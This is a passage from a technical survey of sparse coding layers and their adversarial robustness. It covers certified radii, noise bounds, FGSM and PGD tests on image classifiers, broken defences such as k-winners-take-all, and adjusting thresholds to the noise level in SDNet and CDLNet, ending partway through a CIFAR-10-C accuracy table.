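Replacing δ with its coherence bound, (2k − 1)μ, turns this into a limit on the number of active atoms:

k < ½ + (1 − (2‖w‖ε/m)²)/(2μ).

Without noise, this is the condition for a unique sparse code. For m = ‖w‖ = 1 and μ = 0.05, the limit on active atoms falls from 10.5 without noise to 8 at ε = 0.25 and 4.1 at ε = 0.4. At ε = 0.5 it is below one. Even perpendicular atoms would not help then, because the true code and the estimate can lie on opposite sides of the noisy input, up to 2ε apart.

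The tolerated noise thus rises with the margin and falls as the weights, the number of active atoms or the coherence increase. Romano and colleagues recommend keeping the weights small, which training often does by penalising their squares, and also suggest penalising coherence during training. By the scaling argument, smaller weights help only if the margin shrinks less than the weights do.

The multiclass theorem replaces ‖w‖ with c. Adding a class can only increase c and reduce the margin, so the guarantee can only weaken. Romano and colleagues cite earlier evidence that classifiers with many classes are easier to fool than those with two.

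A correct label doesn't require the correct support. The estimate may contain a false atom as long as the whole code stays close enough to the true one. Since finding the sparsest code is NP-hard, a practical guarantee has to use the error bound of an actual algorithm. The next table gives the tolerated noise for m = ‖w‖ = 1, μ = 0.05 and four active atoms in every layer, with coefficients between 1 and 2:

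| How the algorithm finds the code | Noise must be shorter than |
|---|---|
| Any method that returns an equally sparse code that fits | 0.40 |
| One layer of basis pursuit, λ = 4ε | 0.067 |
| Two layers of basis pursuit | 0.0044 |
| Three layers of basis pursuit | 0.0003 |
| One layer of soft thresholding | no guarantee |

The layered figures come from requiring the margin to exceed ‖w‖ times the error bound for the last code. The layered theorem as printed counts the last layer twice, so it requires an even larger margin. Soft thresholding has no guarantee here because its error bound without noise, 1.40, already exceeds the margin.

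That last result has little relevance to real networks, because training fits their classifiers to the distorted codes the networks produce, not to the true codes.

In a convolutional network, counting non-zeros patch by patch keeps k small inside the network, but the classifier usually combines the whole of the last code, so its error bound contains the square root of the total number of non-zeros. If the last code for a large photograph had 3,900 non-zeros, this factor would be about 62, compared with 2 for a single patch with four.

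These theorems all assume that the dictionaries and the classifier are the true ones, so they do not cover errors from learning. They also assume exactly sparse data and a positive margin for every input. Romano and colleagues defend the margin assumption by noting that networks can often fit their training data perfectly, but acknowledge that real images may not satisfy it. The smallest margin in the data limits the noise allowed for every input, so one ambiguous image can make the guarantee useless. The proof would also work with each input's own margin, but that margin depends on the input's true code, which is unknown for a photograph.

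### A certificate that anyone can compute

The encoder gap τₛ does not require a true code. It is defined using the slack of each atom dⱼ, which is λ − |dⱼᵀ(x − Dẑ)|, where ẑ is the basis pursuit code of x. The gap is the smallest slack that remains after excluding the s atoms with the least slack.

Mehta and Gray (2012) introduced this quantity as the s-margin in *On the Sample Complexity of Predictive Sparse Coding*. To determine how well a classifier trained on sparse codes would perform on new data, they had to bound how much a code changes when the dictionary changes. They let s exceed the number of active atoms because otherwise a single inactive atom about to become active would make the gap almost zero. They also proved a version that keeps the support exactly the same. It allows larger changes to the dictionary when the gap is small, but requires every inactive atom to have enough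 slack and every active coefficient to be well away from zero.

In their work on supervised sparse coding, Sulam and colleagues combined the margin argument with their one-layer result that noise shorter than τₛ/2 moves the code by at most ε/√(1 − δₛ). This gives a certificate: the label cannot change for any noise of length up to

r = min(τₛ/2, m√(1 − δₛ)/c).

The length r is the certified radius. With a gap of 0.1, a margin of 0.2, δₛ = 0.5 and c = 2, half the gap is 0.05 and the margin term is 0.2 × 0.71/2 = 0.071, so r is the smaller of the two, 0.05. A larger margin would not increase r, because the gap limits it. If the margin fell below 0.14, it would limit r instead.

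The margin m now comes from the computed code, so the certificate applies to a single image. It guarantees only that the label stays the same, so a classifier that mislabels the clean image will give the noisy one the same wrong label.

Every choice of s gives a valid certificate. Increasing s widens the gap by setting aside more atoms, but it also increases δₛ, because a larger set can contain more similar atoms. The best s balances these two effects. For the earlier atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with the input (0.6, 0.8) and λ = 0.5, the basis pursuit code is (0, 0, 0.5), and the slacks are 0.2, 0.1 and 0. If the score of class A is the third coefficient and the score of class B is the sum of the other two, then m = 0.5 and c = √3 ≈ 1.73.

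| Atoms set aside, s | Half the gap | Margin term | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

Setting aside all three atoms gives no certificate, because three atoms in a plane can cancel completely. The best certified radius is therefore 0.1. The shortest noise that makes the two classes tie is (−0.3, 0.1), which has length 0.32 and changes the code to (0, 0.22, 0.22). The certified radius is about a third of that length.

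Exactly sparse data automatically have a good encoder gap. If a clean input has k active atoms with k < ⅓(1 + 1/μ), the earlier one-layer calculation shows that every atom outside the support has slack greater than λ/2. The certificate then allows noise up to λ/4, which matches the rule λ = 4ε in the theorem based on a true code. The encoder gap is therefore the weaker assumption, and it gives a much smaller bound. With four active atoms, μ = 0.05, λ = 0.4 and ε = 0.1, the code moves by at most 0.11, while the bound on its distance from the true code is 1.5. Most of that distance is shrinkage common to the clean and noisy codes.

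The RIP constant is still hard to compute, so Sulam and colleagues replace it with the Babel function. This function sums each atom's s − 1 largest absolute inner products with other atoms and takes the largest of these sums. Its value is never more than (s − 1)μ, and it is much smaller when only a few pairs of atoms are similar.

The certificate also requires the exact basis pursuit solution, because the slacks come from conditions that hold at the minimum. The code from a network that stops after a few ISTA steps does not satisfy these conditions. Sulam and colleagues therefore use an iterative algorithm to find the support and then solve for the coefficients exactly.

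### The certificate on synthetic data and handwritten digits

Sulam and colleagues first tested the certificate on exactly sparse synthetic signals in 100 dimensions, with two classes and a dictionary of 120 atoms. They discarded signals with a margin below 0.05, so the classifier made no mistakes on clean inputs. They attacked the classifier with projected gradient descent, which changes the input in many small steps that each increase the classifier's loss, and keeps the total change within a set length. No attack within the certified radius changed a label. Accuracy also held for slightly stronger attacks, so the radius was somewhat conservative.

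For real images, they used the MNIST digits and trained a dictionary of 256 atoms and a linear classifier. They first trained the dictionary to reconstruct the images, then trained both parts for classification, gradually raising λ to 0.2 in one model and 0.3 in the other. They measured certified accuracy at a given radius, which is the percentage of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which the certificate reaches that radius.

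The comparison was with randomized smoothing, which can certify any classifier. It classifies many copies of the input, each with random Gaussian noise added, and returns the most common label. If a large enough majority of the copies get the same label, a small change to the input can't change the result. Each noise level gives a different smoothed classifier, and more noise allows a larger certified radius but lowers accuracy.

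On 200 test images, the two methods had comparable certified accuracy. With so few images, a certified accuracy near 50 per cent has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, so the test could not have detected a small difference. The practical differences are clearer:

| | Encoder gap | Randomized smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | a linear classifier on basis pursuit codes | any classifier |
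| Changes the classifier | no | yes, by adding noise and taking a vote |
| Type of guarantee | certain | 0.01 per cent chance of failure in this test |
| Computation per image | one exact code and its slacks | predictions for many noisy copies |

No slack can exceed λ, so the encoder gap cannot either, and the certified radius is at most λ/2, or 0.1 and 0.15 for the two MNIST models. The theory scales inputs to a length of at most 1, so on that scale even the larger limit is 15 per cent of the maximum input length. Raising λ increases the limit, but it also removes more detail from the code and makes classification harder. The model with λ = 0.3 reached larger radii than the one with λ = 0.2 but was less accurate. If λ exceeds every atom's response to every image, the code is always zero and the label is the same whatever the input.

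The MNIST dictionary was also an easy case. The images have 784 pixels, so 256 atoms are far from overcomplete, and the training objective included a penalty that pushed the atoms towards being perpendicular. If they were exactly perpendicular, basis pursuit would be the same as soft thresholding, and an ordinary layer could compute it. The test is therefore weak evidence about the benefit of basis pursuit for overcomplete dictionaries.

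We can avoid the cap of λ/2 for a dictionary like this one. Noise of length ε moves the basis pursuit reconstruction by at most ε. If the atoms are linearly independent, then ‖Dx‖ ≥ σ‖x‖ for every x, where σ > 0 is the smallest singular value of D and is easy to compute. The code therefore moves by at most ε/σ for noise of any length, and the certified radius becomes mσ/c, with no condition on the gap. An overcomplete dictionary has σ = 0, so the encoder gap is still needed there.

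### Performance under attack on new images

A certificate covers one image at a time. To predict how a model will perform on images it has never seen, Sulam and colleagues prove a bound on the difference between its robust risk on N training examples and its robust risk on the whole population. Robust risk is the average loss when an adversary may add the worst possible noise of length ε to every input. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound has two main terms, one proportional to √(dp/N), where dp is the number of entries in the dictionary, and the other proportional to (1 + ε)²√s/N.

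The noise length ε appears only in the part of the bound that shrinks as 1/N, so an adversary adds little to the bound when there are many examples. But the theorem holds only if the encoder gap exceeds 2ε on every example, and the required number of examples grows as 1/(τₛ − 2ε)², so a gap barely above 2ε requires a very large dataset. Increasing λ or s widens the gap, but as before, a higher λ can raise the training error, and a higher s brings δₛ closer to 1.

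New images may have a smaller gap than the training images. The proof accounts for this by holding back half of the data, measuring the gap on that half and estimating how often a new image's gap will be too small. It assigns the largest possible loss to images whose gap is too small.

The bound is far too loose to give a useful numerical prediction for the MNIST model. With d = 784, p = 256, λ = 0.2 and the 60,000 MNIST training images, its main term is at least 6.6 times the largest possible loss. Reducing that term to the largest possible loss would take about 3.4 million images, and the bound would still be uninformative. The theorem is useful for showing how the bound depends on the noise and the gap. Mehta and Gray had obtained a similar dependence on √(dp/N) without an adversary, so requiring robustness leaves the main term essentially unchanged.

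Neither result explains why training should produce a dictionary with a useful gap. Mehta and Gray found non-trivial gaps on real data when they set aside a few more atoms than were active, and Sulam and colleagues found positive gaps on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. Sulam and colleagues leave the reason as an open question. For convolutional dictionaries, they expect the coherence conditions to become prohibitive and suggest using a gap that counts atoms locally.

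### A similar certificate for ReLU networks

An ordinary ReLU layer also has inactive units, and the input must move some distance before one of them becomes active. Muthukumar and Sulam (2022), in *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors*, used this distance to extend the certificate to standard networks. A function is Lipschitz if its output never moves by more than a fixed multiple of the input's movement. Their version is local because the multiple applies only near one input, and sparse because a chosen set of outputs must stay at zero there.

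For a unit with filter wⱼ and bias bⱼ, the response before the ReLU is wⱼᵀx + bⱼ. If this response is negative, the unit stays inactive for any noise shorter than

|wⱼᵀx + bⱼ|/‖wⱼ‖.

This distance plays the role that half the slack played in basis pursuit. For any set of inactive units, the smallest of their distances is the radius within which all of them stay inactive. Inside that radius they can't pass on any noise, so the output moves by at most the size of the noise times the largest factor by which the matrix of the remaining units' filters can stretch a vector.

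In the three-atom example with λ = 0.9, subtracting the threshold from the responses gives −0.3, −0.1 and 0.1, so the ReLU code is (0, 0, 0.1). With the same two classes, the margin is 0.1 and c is 1.73.

| Units held at zero | Holds for noise up to | Code moves by at most | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | any length | 1.41ε | 0.041 |
| First | 0.3 | 1.34ε | 0.043 |
| First and second | 0.1 | ε | 0.058 |

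The first row is the usual certificate, which uses one multiple for all inputs. Accounting for the inactive units increases the radius by about 40 per cent. The true distance to a tie is 0.1, so the certificate is again conservative. (Muthukumar and Sulam use twice the largest stretching factor of the final weight matrix in place of c. Here that is 2.83 instead of 1.73, which lowers the radius in the last row from 0.058 to 0.035.)

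A deep network's multiple is the product of its layers' multiples. If each of three layers had a multiple of 2, the network's would be 8, and lowering each to 1.5 would reduce it to 3.4. Noise also grows on its way to a deeper layer, so the distance at which a unit there switches on has to be divided by the multiples of the layers before it. Muthukumar and Sulam trained fully connected networks on MNIST and on photographs of house numbers, with varying amounts of a penalty that encourages perpendicular filters, and report multiples two to three times smaller than the global ones.

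The algorithm picks a noise length, then goes through the layers in order and holds as many units at zero as that length allows. If the margin is then large enough, the algorithm tries a longer noise vector, and otherwise a shorter one. This avoids trying every combination of inactive units in every layer, which would take far too long. Muthukumar and Sulam prove that for ReLU networks this search finds the largest radius that their formula can certify, to any desired precision.

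Within the certified region, the full network gives exactly the same outputs as a smaller network without the units held at zero. The smaller network can still be nonlinear, because its remaining units may switch on or off. Some unit is often close to its threshold, and a certificate that required every unit to stay in its present state would then have a radius close to zero. This certificate can leave that unit out of the set held at zero.

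The certificate doesn't require unit-length filters, negative biases, low coherence, data with a true sparse code, or a layer whose output can reconstruct its input. An ordinary network can therefore have a guarantee based on sparse activity without solving a sparse coding problem. Muthukumar and Sulam found that in a two-layer network trained on MNIST, at most half of the units in each layer were active for any test image, which leaves many candidates for the inactive set.

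Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues proposed in 2017, use a training penalty to keep the stretching factor of each layer's weight matrix close to 1. Muthukumar and Sulam refine this approach to robustness, pointing out that only the filters left after removing the inactive units need a small factor. A layer may therefore stretch some inputs strongly and still be stable around a given image.

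Computing a new stretching factor for each image is slow, so Muthukumar and Sulam use a version of the Babel function, a measure of coherence, to bound the factor for all sets of filters of a given size. These bounds can be computed in advance, so new images can be certified quickly. The bounds are smaller when the filters overlap little.

Muthukumar and Sulam also bound the robust risk of ReLU networks. As in the sparse coding result, the length of the noise affects only a term that shrinks as 1/N, but another term depends on the number of weights. The bound is therefore vacuous for networks with many more weights than training examples, which includes most modern ones. They attribute the dependence on the number of weights to their method of proof and conjecture that other techniques could remove it.

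## Tests against adversarial perturbations

The length of the shortest perturbation that can change a network's label lies between the length a certificate guarantees to be safe and the length of a successful attack. A failed attack does little to narrow this range, because a better attack might have succeeded. In early experiments, networks that used basis pursuit were harder to fool than ordinary ones, but most of these tests used a weak attack. Networks with sparse coding in their first layer, or in every layer, have since failed against stronger attacks.

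### One-step and multi-step attacks

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's architecture and weights, and can therefore compute how the loss changes with each pixel. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes this gradient once, then raises or lowers each pixel by the same amount α, whichever increases the loss. If the loss were a linear function of the image, no other change of at most α per pixel could increase it more. The network isn't linear, so the gradient at the clean image can be a poor predictor of how the loss changes further away.

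Sulam and colleagues tested their certificate with projected gradient descent (PGD), which recomputes the gradient after each small step. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't know the weights and has to query the network or craft the perturbation on a different one.

FGSM limits the change to each pixel, while the theorems limit the length ε of the whole perturbation. For an image with d values, a limit of α per pixel allows a length of up to α√d.

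### Layered basis pursuit and deep pursuit under FGSM

Romano and colleagues first tested a single layer on synthetic signals. Each signal combined four atoms with coefficients between 1 and 2, and a random linear classifier with a weight vector of length 1 labeled the signals. They kept only signals with a margin of at least 1. They used two dictionaries in 100 dimensions, one with 40 atoms and the other with 150.

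With 40 atoms, thresholding and basis pursuit were about equally robust to FGSM because the dictionary had a very low coherence, μ. With 150 atoms, basis pursuit was clearly more robust, and the theoretical guarantee for thresholding fell to zero. For these coefficients, the error bound for thresholding is at least 28μ even without noise, so it stays below the margin only if μ is below 0.036. That is impossible with 150 atoms in 100 dimensions, where μ is always at least 0.058. Basis pursuit needs only μ ≤ 0.091, and its guarantee then covers noise up to a length of 0.067, or 0.033 in the stricter form that Romano and colleagues plotted. Both algorithms withstood more FGSM noise than their guarantees covered.

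The next tests used real images. The MNIST network had three convolutional layers with 64, 128 and 512 filters, followed by a fully connected layer. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes instead of 10, three layers with 32, 64 and 128 filters fed into an ordinary four-layer network. Only the first three layers used basis pursuit. On all three datasets, layered basis pursuit was consistently more robust to FGSM than the forward pass.

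The two networks had the same number of parameters but different filters. Romano and colleagues would have preferred to give both the same dictionaries, as the theorems assume. They let each network learn its own because dictionaries trained for reconstruction classify poorly, and training for classification produces different dictionaries for the two algorithms. The basis pursuit network was more robust to FGSM, but the cause could be the better sparse coding, the different filters or both. Running an ordinary forward pass with the basis pursuit network's filters would help separate these effects.

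Cazenavette and colleagues compared four kinds of network on CIFAR-10: the forward pass, layered basis pursuit, and deep pursuit with and without skip connections. Deep pursuit infers the codes of all layers together. They trained a separate model for each number of iterations and computed the FGSM gradient through all the iterations. In the main comparison, every model classified about 90 per cent of the clean images correctly, so lower clean accuracy does not explain any model's robustness.

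Deep pursuit without skip connections needed more iterations than layered basis pursuit to show a benefit, but eventually became about as robust. With skip connections, it overtook layered basis pursuit almost immediately. This second comparison changes both the inference method and the architecture, because the layered basis pursuit network had no skip connections. Skip connections also made sufficiently deep feed-forward networks more robust to FGSM, without any iterations. Joint inference alone therefore showed no clear advantage in this shallow network, though the errors it is meant to prevent would matter more in a deep one.

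The pursuit networks gained most of their robustness after their training error had levelled off, while the forward-pass network became less robust as training continued, so the gap between them depends on when training stops. In deep pursuit with skip connections, models trained with more iterations also had a lower deep frame potential, meaning their atoms overlapped less on average. Iterating during training evidently changes the filters as well as how the network uses them.

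### Grouped penalties

Szeghy and colleagues tested single layers with penalties that switch whole groups of coefficients on or off. Their attack applied the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) for 20 steps, each one twentieth of the total perturbation allowed.

The synthetic dictionary had 300 atoms in 100 dimensions, divided into 75 groups of four. Each signal used eight complete groups, so 32 coefficients were active. The coherence theorems cover far fewer active atoms, because the coherence of such a dictionary is at least 0.082, which limits their guarantee for ordinary basis pursuit to at most four. With a margin of 0.1, ordinary basis pursuit had low accuracy even on clean signals, and its accuracy fell quickly under attack. The grouped version classified every signal correctly under weak attacks, but it had the advantage of being given the true groups. A pooled version, which passes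 only the length of each group's coefficient vector to the classifier, made no errors on its own synthetic dataset for perturbations up to about 0.14.

The MNIST experiment used 256 atoms in 32 groups of eight, although the true groups are unknown. Pooled basis pursuit was still the most accurate of the three pursuit methods, both on clean images and under attack. The ranking of the other two, ordinary and grouped basis pursuit, depended on the strength of the attack. Adding a training term that widens the gap between active and inactive groups helped ordinary and pooled basis pursuit slightly but harmed the grouped version.

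Szeghy and colleagues also trained three feed-forward networks to imitate the pooled codes. One of these, a transformer, had the highest accuracy on MNIST under large perturbations. However, the attack computed those perturbations for the pooled pursuit network and then applied them to the transformer, so the two results aren't comparable. Szeghy and colleagues consider both MNIST and this attack too simple to represent real-world conditions. The step size also limits the attack, because a pixel can reach its maximum allowed change only if all 20 steps move it in the same direction.

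### Networks with lateral competition

The locally competitive algorithm of Rozell and colleagues solves basis pursuit with a network of neuron-like units that inhibit one another. Each unit j has an internal state uⱼ, which changes over time according to

τ duⱼ/dt = dⱼᵀx − Σ(dⱼᵀdᵢ)zᵢ − uⱼ, with zⱼ = ReLU(uⱼ − λ).

The sum runs over all other units and is the same mutual inhibition as in ISTA. The constant τ sets how fast the states change. When the states stop changing, another ISTA step would leave the code unchanged, so the code is a basis pursuit solution with non-negative coefficients.

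In *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020) give a geometric reason why this competition might help. A change to the image at right angles to a ReLU unit's filter has no effect on that unit. In a competitive layer, the same change usually excites some other unit, which then inhibits the first. To activate a particular unit, an attacker therefore has to make the image look more like that unit's pattern. On MNIST, the perturbations tended to resemble the target digit, so a person could often recognise it.

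The experiment compared fully connected networks with and without a competitive first layer, on MNIST and on cropped greyscale CIFAR-10 images. Both kinds had the same number of trainable weights, similar accuracy and equally well-calibrated confidence. The attack chose a wrong label at random and changed the image along the gradient, with no limit on the total change, until the network gave that label 90 per cent confidence. Over 10,000 test images per dataset, fooling the competitive network took a larger perturbation in all but one configuration. The advantage was smaller on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, and smaller with deeper classifiers.

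The networks in this comparison also differ in training, not only in inference. The competitive layer learned its dictionary from unlabeled images, while the ordinary network learned all its weights from labeled ones. A dictionary trained to reconstruct images might make a network harder to fool even without competition between units.

### Why a gradient attack can miss the perturbation

A gradient attack can overstate the benefit of basis pursuit, as the earlier three-atom example shows with the input (0.6, 0.8), λ = 0.5 and the same two classes. Class A's score is the third coefficient and class B's is the sum of the other two, so the ReLU layer and basis pursuit both give class A. The attacker may change each input value by at most α.

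| | Smallest α that can produce a tie | Smallest α at which FGSM produces a tie |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU layer | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Basis pursuit | 0.25 | 0.36 |

Basis pursuit is more robust than the ReLU layer here by a factor of 1.5, but FGSM overstates the factor as 2.1. In the ReLU layer all three atoms are active, so the gradient contains information about all of them. In basis pursuit only the third atom is active, so the gradient shows only how to weaken that atom, by lowering both input values. The better attack lowers the first value and raises the second, which brings the second atom into the code. The gradient at the clean input doesn't reflect this effect because a small change leaves the second atom inactive.

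More steps alone don't help. With α = 0.3, a multi-step attack from the clean input keeps lowering both values until it reaches (0.3, 0.5), where the label is still A. The input (0.3, 1.1) is also within the budget, and its code (0, 0.42, 0.22) gives class B. An attack that starts from a random point within the budget finds this input about one time in five, when the second atom is active at the start. Twenty random starts would almost certainly find it. Random starts are especially important for sparse codes because they have more inactive units than ordinary networks.

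Unrolling ISTA can also limit how far from an image the gradient stays accurate. The exact solution has derivative G⁻¹D_Sᵀ, where S is the set of active atoms and G contains their inner products. As long as S stays the same, each ISTA step multiplies the difference between the network's derivative and this one by |1 − ηg| along each eigenvector of G, where g is the eigenvalue and η is the step size, so the difference can shrink or grow. For two atoms with an inner product of 0.8, the largest eigenvalue is 1.8. With η = 1.2 the factor is 1.16, and the difference grows about 19-fold over 20 steps unless a coefficient reaches zero first. The output then changes so abruptly that the gradient is accurate only in a tiny neighbourhood of the image. This could happen in the networks of Cazenavette and colleagues, whose step sizes are learned.

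A gradient can also become too small to use. It is a product of the derivatives of all the steps and layers, and if many of these are small, the result may be close to rounding error. FGSM uses only the sign of each entry, so it would take a full-sized step in a direction that rounding error has partly determined.

An attacker can avoid some of these problems by solving basis pursuit exactly and using G⁻¹D_Sᵀ directly. If the solution is unique for every input, the code changes continuously as the input moves from the clean image to the adversarial one. This makes exact basis pursuit easier to evaluate properly than some other sparse activations.

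### The k-winners-take-all defence

*Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (2019) proposed one of those activations, k-winners-take-all, as a defence. It keeps the k largest responses in a layer and sets the rest to zero. Like basis pursuit, it produces sparse codes through competition among units. But when one unit replaces another in the top k, the first unit's output jumps from zero to its full value and the other's drops to zero. Small changes to the image therefore cause large jumps in the prediction, which make the gradient nearly useless to an attacker.

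The k-winners-take-all defence appeared to work against several white-box attacks, including PGD. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues then broke it and 12 other published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Their attack on k-winners-take-all used PGD with 400 iterations and averaged gradients to better estimate the direction in which to perturb the input, according to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020). The jumps in the activation function had kept the earlier attacks from finding adversarial examples that still existed.

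Almost all of the 13 defences had already faced attacks that their papers described as adaptive, meaning designed for the particular defence. Tramèr and colleagues found that these were often copies of attacks that had broken earlier defences. Their own attacks were simpler and used only existing tools. The researchers who proposed 12 of the defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those who proposed the other did not reply.

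A fair test of basis pursuit would run an attack with many steps and several random starts, and check that more steps don't lower the accuracy further. The attacker would differentiate through the sparse coding layer, or replace the part that is hard to differentiate with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. The test would also include attacks that need no gradient, because a black-box attack that succeeds more often than a white-box one is a sign that the gradients are misleading.

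The choice of baseline also matters. An additional ISTA step needs two matrix multiplications, one by D and one by Dᵀ, whereas an ordinary layer needs one. A layer with ten additional steps therefore needs about 21 times as much computation as an ordinary layer. A feed-forward network with the same number of parameters, such as the one Romano and colleagues used, does far less computation. The test should include a feed-forward network that uses the same amount of computation, and another that has undergone adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial images generated as it trains.

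### Multi-step attacks on sparse coding networks

Tests of some sparse coding networks meet several of these requirements. Teti, in *LCANets* (2022), put a locally competitive layer at the front of a 50-layer residual network. Earlier sparse coding defences had cleaned the image before an ordinary network classified it, and the attackers had known little or nothing about the sparse coding step. *LCANets* describes its attacks as the first with full knowledge of a sparse coding layer in a convolutional network, although Cazenavette and colleagues had already run FGSM through all the iterations of theirs.

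On UCF-101, a dataset of videos of human actions, the network with the competitive layer performed comparably to an adversarially trained network under a black-box attack. It was not robust to PGD with full knowledge of the layer. *LCANets* concludes that sparse coding layers are "not very robust to white-box attacks", contrary to earlier hypotheses. This contrast suggests that much of the apparent protection came from the attacker's lack of knowledge of the layer. Transferred and black-box attacks therefore provide only limited evidence about the robustness of other sparse networks.

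Putting one competitive layer in front of a large ordinary network is a limited test, because the later layers can still amplify any noise that gets through. In *Boosting Adversarial Robustness and Generalization with Dictionary Structure*, Hou, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested a version of the residual network ResNet18 in which a sparse coding layer replaces each convolutional layer. This design, known as SDNet, is a form of layered basis pursuit. They attacked it on CIFAR-10 with adaptive PGD, allowing each pixel to change by up to 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1.

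With λ fixed at 0.1, the sparse network's accuracy under attack was 0.01 per cent. Tuning λ raised it to 0.13 per cent, still far below the 10 per cent expected from random guessing. Accuracy can't fall below zero, so the sparse coding layers improved on an ordinary ResNet18 by at most 0.13 percentage points in this test. The same network had been more robust than ResNet18 to random noise.

The result is consistent with the theorems. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so this attack can add noise of length 1.74. If the typical pixel value is about 0.5, the noise is roughly 6 per cent as long as the image. In the earlier example, the guarantee for three layers of basis pursuit required noise shorter than 0.03 per cent of the patch's length. The test shows that the theoretical advantage of basis pursuit doesn't carry over to perturbations of the size researchers commonly use, but the sparse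 network may still have an advantage against much smaller ones.

Hou and colleagues blame the squared misfit ‖x − Dz‖², because squaring gives a few large errors a strong influence on the code. They propose to replace part of it with the sum of absolute errors:

(β/2)‖x − Dz‖² + ((1 − β)/2)‖x − Dz‖₁ + λ‖z‖₁.

Each layer has its own β, a value between 0 and 1 that is learned during training. The algorithm resembles ISTA, but each step gives less weight to the parts of the input that the current code reconstructs badly.

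This explanation can account for only part of the problem. The attack changes each pixel by at most 8/255, so it creates no large outliers in the input, though a few large errors could develop in later layers. An attacker can also keep the perturbation within the span of the active atoms, where it may leave no unexplained error for the new term to reduce.

The modified layers did better when combined with adversarial training. Hou and colleagues added them to leading defences from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, and report higher robustness for several sizes of perturbation, measured both per pixel and by total length. They tested against attacks including AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, and one that approximates the gradient of components that are hard to differentiate. *LCANets* likewise reports that a competitive first layer made adversarially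 trained networks significantly more robust.

Other positive results are harder to interpret. *Sparse Coding Frontend for Robust Neural Networks* (2021) presents a front end trained only on clean images and reports promising results on CIFAR-10 under attacks whose size is measured in three ways. In *LCANets++*, Dibbo, Moore and colleagues (2023) used competition in several layers of an audio classifier. The classifier was more robust to FGSM, PGD and black-box attacks than both a standard network and one with a single competitive layer. However, doing better than an undefended network is weak evidence of robustness, since a strong attack can reduce such a network's accuracy to almost nothing.

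Adversarial training doesn't remove the need for strong tests either. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences which add adversarial training to another technique were less robust than adversarial training alone. If the attack used in training can't find adversarial examples for the modified network, the network doesn't learn to resist them. For sparse coding layers, that could happen whenever the gradient doesn't account for an inactive atom, as in the three-atom example. The gains from combining sparse coding with adversarial training are therefore convincing only if they persist under a stronger attack than the one used in training, and when the comparison is with an adversarially trained network that uses as much computation as the sparse one.

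## Tests on random noise, and setting the threshold to the noise level

The theorem for basis pursuit sets the penalty weight λ to 4ε, and the usual rule for random noise sets it to about 3.5σ for a dictionary of 512 atoms. In both cases, λ is proportional to the noise level. A trained layer has fixed biases, so its threshold can suit only one noise level. If the theory applies to real networks, they should handle noisy images better when the threshold rises with the noise.

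### What a fixed threshold does

Suppose a ReLU layer has 512 nearly perpendicular atoms, and the input contains five of them. The response of every other atom is pure noise with standard deviation σ. When σ = 1, a threshold of 3.5 sets almost all of these responses to zero. The table compares this fixed threshold with one that follows the noise:

| Noise σ | False atoms, λ = 3.5 | A response of 10 becomes, λ = 3.5 | False atoms, λ = 3.5σ | A response of 10 becomes, λ = 3.5σ |
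|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 6.5 | 0.1 | 8.25 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 6.5 | 0.1 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 20 | 6.5 | 0.1 | 3 |

When the noise doubles, the fixed threshold lets through about 20 false atoms, four times the number of true ones. When the noise halves, the fixed threshold shrinks every true coefficient by twice as much as necessary and needlessly deletes weak ones. The adjusted threshold keeps false atoms out at every noise level, but at σ = 2 it also deletes any true response below 7. Adjusting λ can therefore limit the damage from noise, but it can't recover responses too weak to distinguish from the noise.

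Janjušević, Khalilian-Gourtani and Wang (2021) tested this prediction on image denoising with *CDLNet*, a network that unrolls up to 30 ISTA steps, each with its own weights. They made every threshold a linear function of the noise level σ, τ₀ + τ₁σ, and learned τ₀ and τ₁ in training. For comparison, they trained the same network with thresholds that did not depend on σ. Training used noise with σ between 1 and 20, on a pixel scale from 0 to 255, and both versions performed about equally well in that range. At higher noise levels, up to σ = 50, the version with fixed thresholds deteriorated badly, while the adaptive one nearly matched networks trained for each specific level.

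FFDNet, an ordinary denoising network that receives the noise level σ as an extra input, also lost quality above its training range, though less than the networks with fixed thresholds. Performance above that range therefore depended on how a network used σ as well as on whether it received σ. Most of these tests supplied the true σ, but an estimate computed from patches of the noisy image gave almost the same results.

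Janjušević and colleagues also discuss a remedy without sparse coding. Mohan and colleagues removed every bias from a denoising network, so that doubling the input doubles the output. This network also worked at noise levels outside its training range, although it did slightly worse than the original within that range. The fixed thresholds therefore seem to cause the failure, which can be corrected in more than one way.

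### SDNet: raising λ at test time

Dai, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Sparse Convolutional Model for Visual Recognition*, applied the idea to classification with SDNet, which Hou and colleagues later attacked. Each sparse coding layer runs two iterations of FISTA, the accelerated version of ISTA, and learns its dictionary from the label loss, with the dictionary's atoms kept at unit length. The main version, SDNet-18, replaces only the first convolution of ResNet-18 with a sparse coding layer. It classifies 95.20 per cent of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 95.54 per cent for ResNet-18, and trains at almost the same speed.

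Training uses λ = 0.1. To choose a larger λ for noisy test images, Dai and colleagues first add noise to the training images at several strengths and find the λ that gives the highest accuracy at each. They also record the average size of the remainder x − Dz, which grows with the noise. They fit a straight line relating this size to the best λ, and use it to choose λ from the remainder measured on the test images. The method doesn't require labels for the test images, but the user must know the type of noise, because each type has its own line.

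The test images came from CIFAR-10-C, a benchmark that applies artificial corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test set at five severities. The table gives the accuracy under Gaussian noise, in per cent:

| Severity | ResNet-18 | SDNet-18, λ = 0.1 | SDNet-18, adjusted λ | Adjusted λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.43 | 81.78 | 84.76 | 0.49 |
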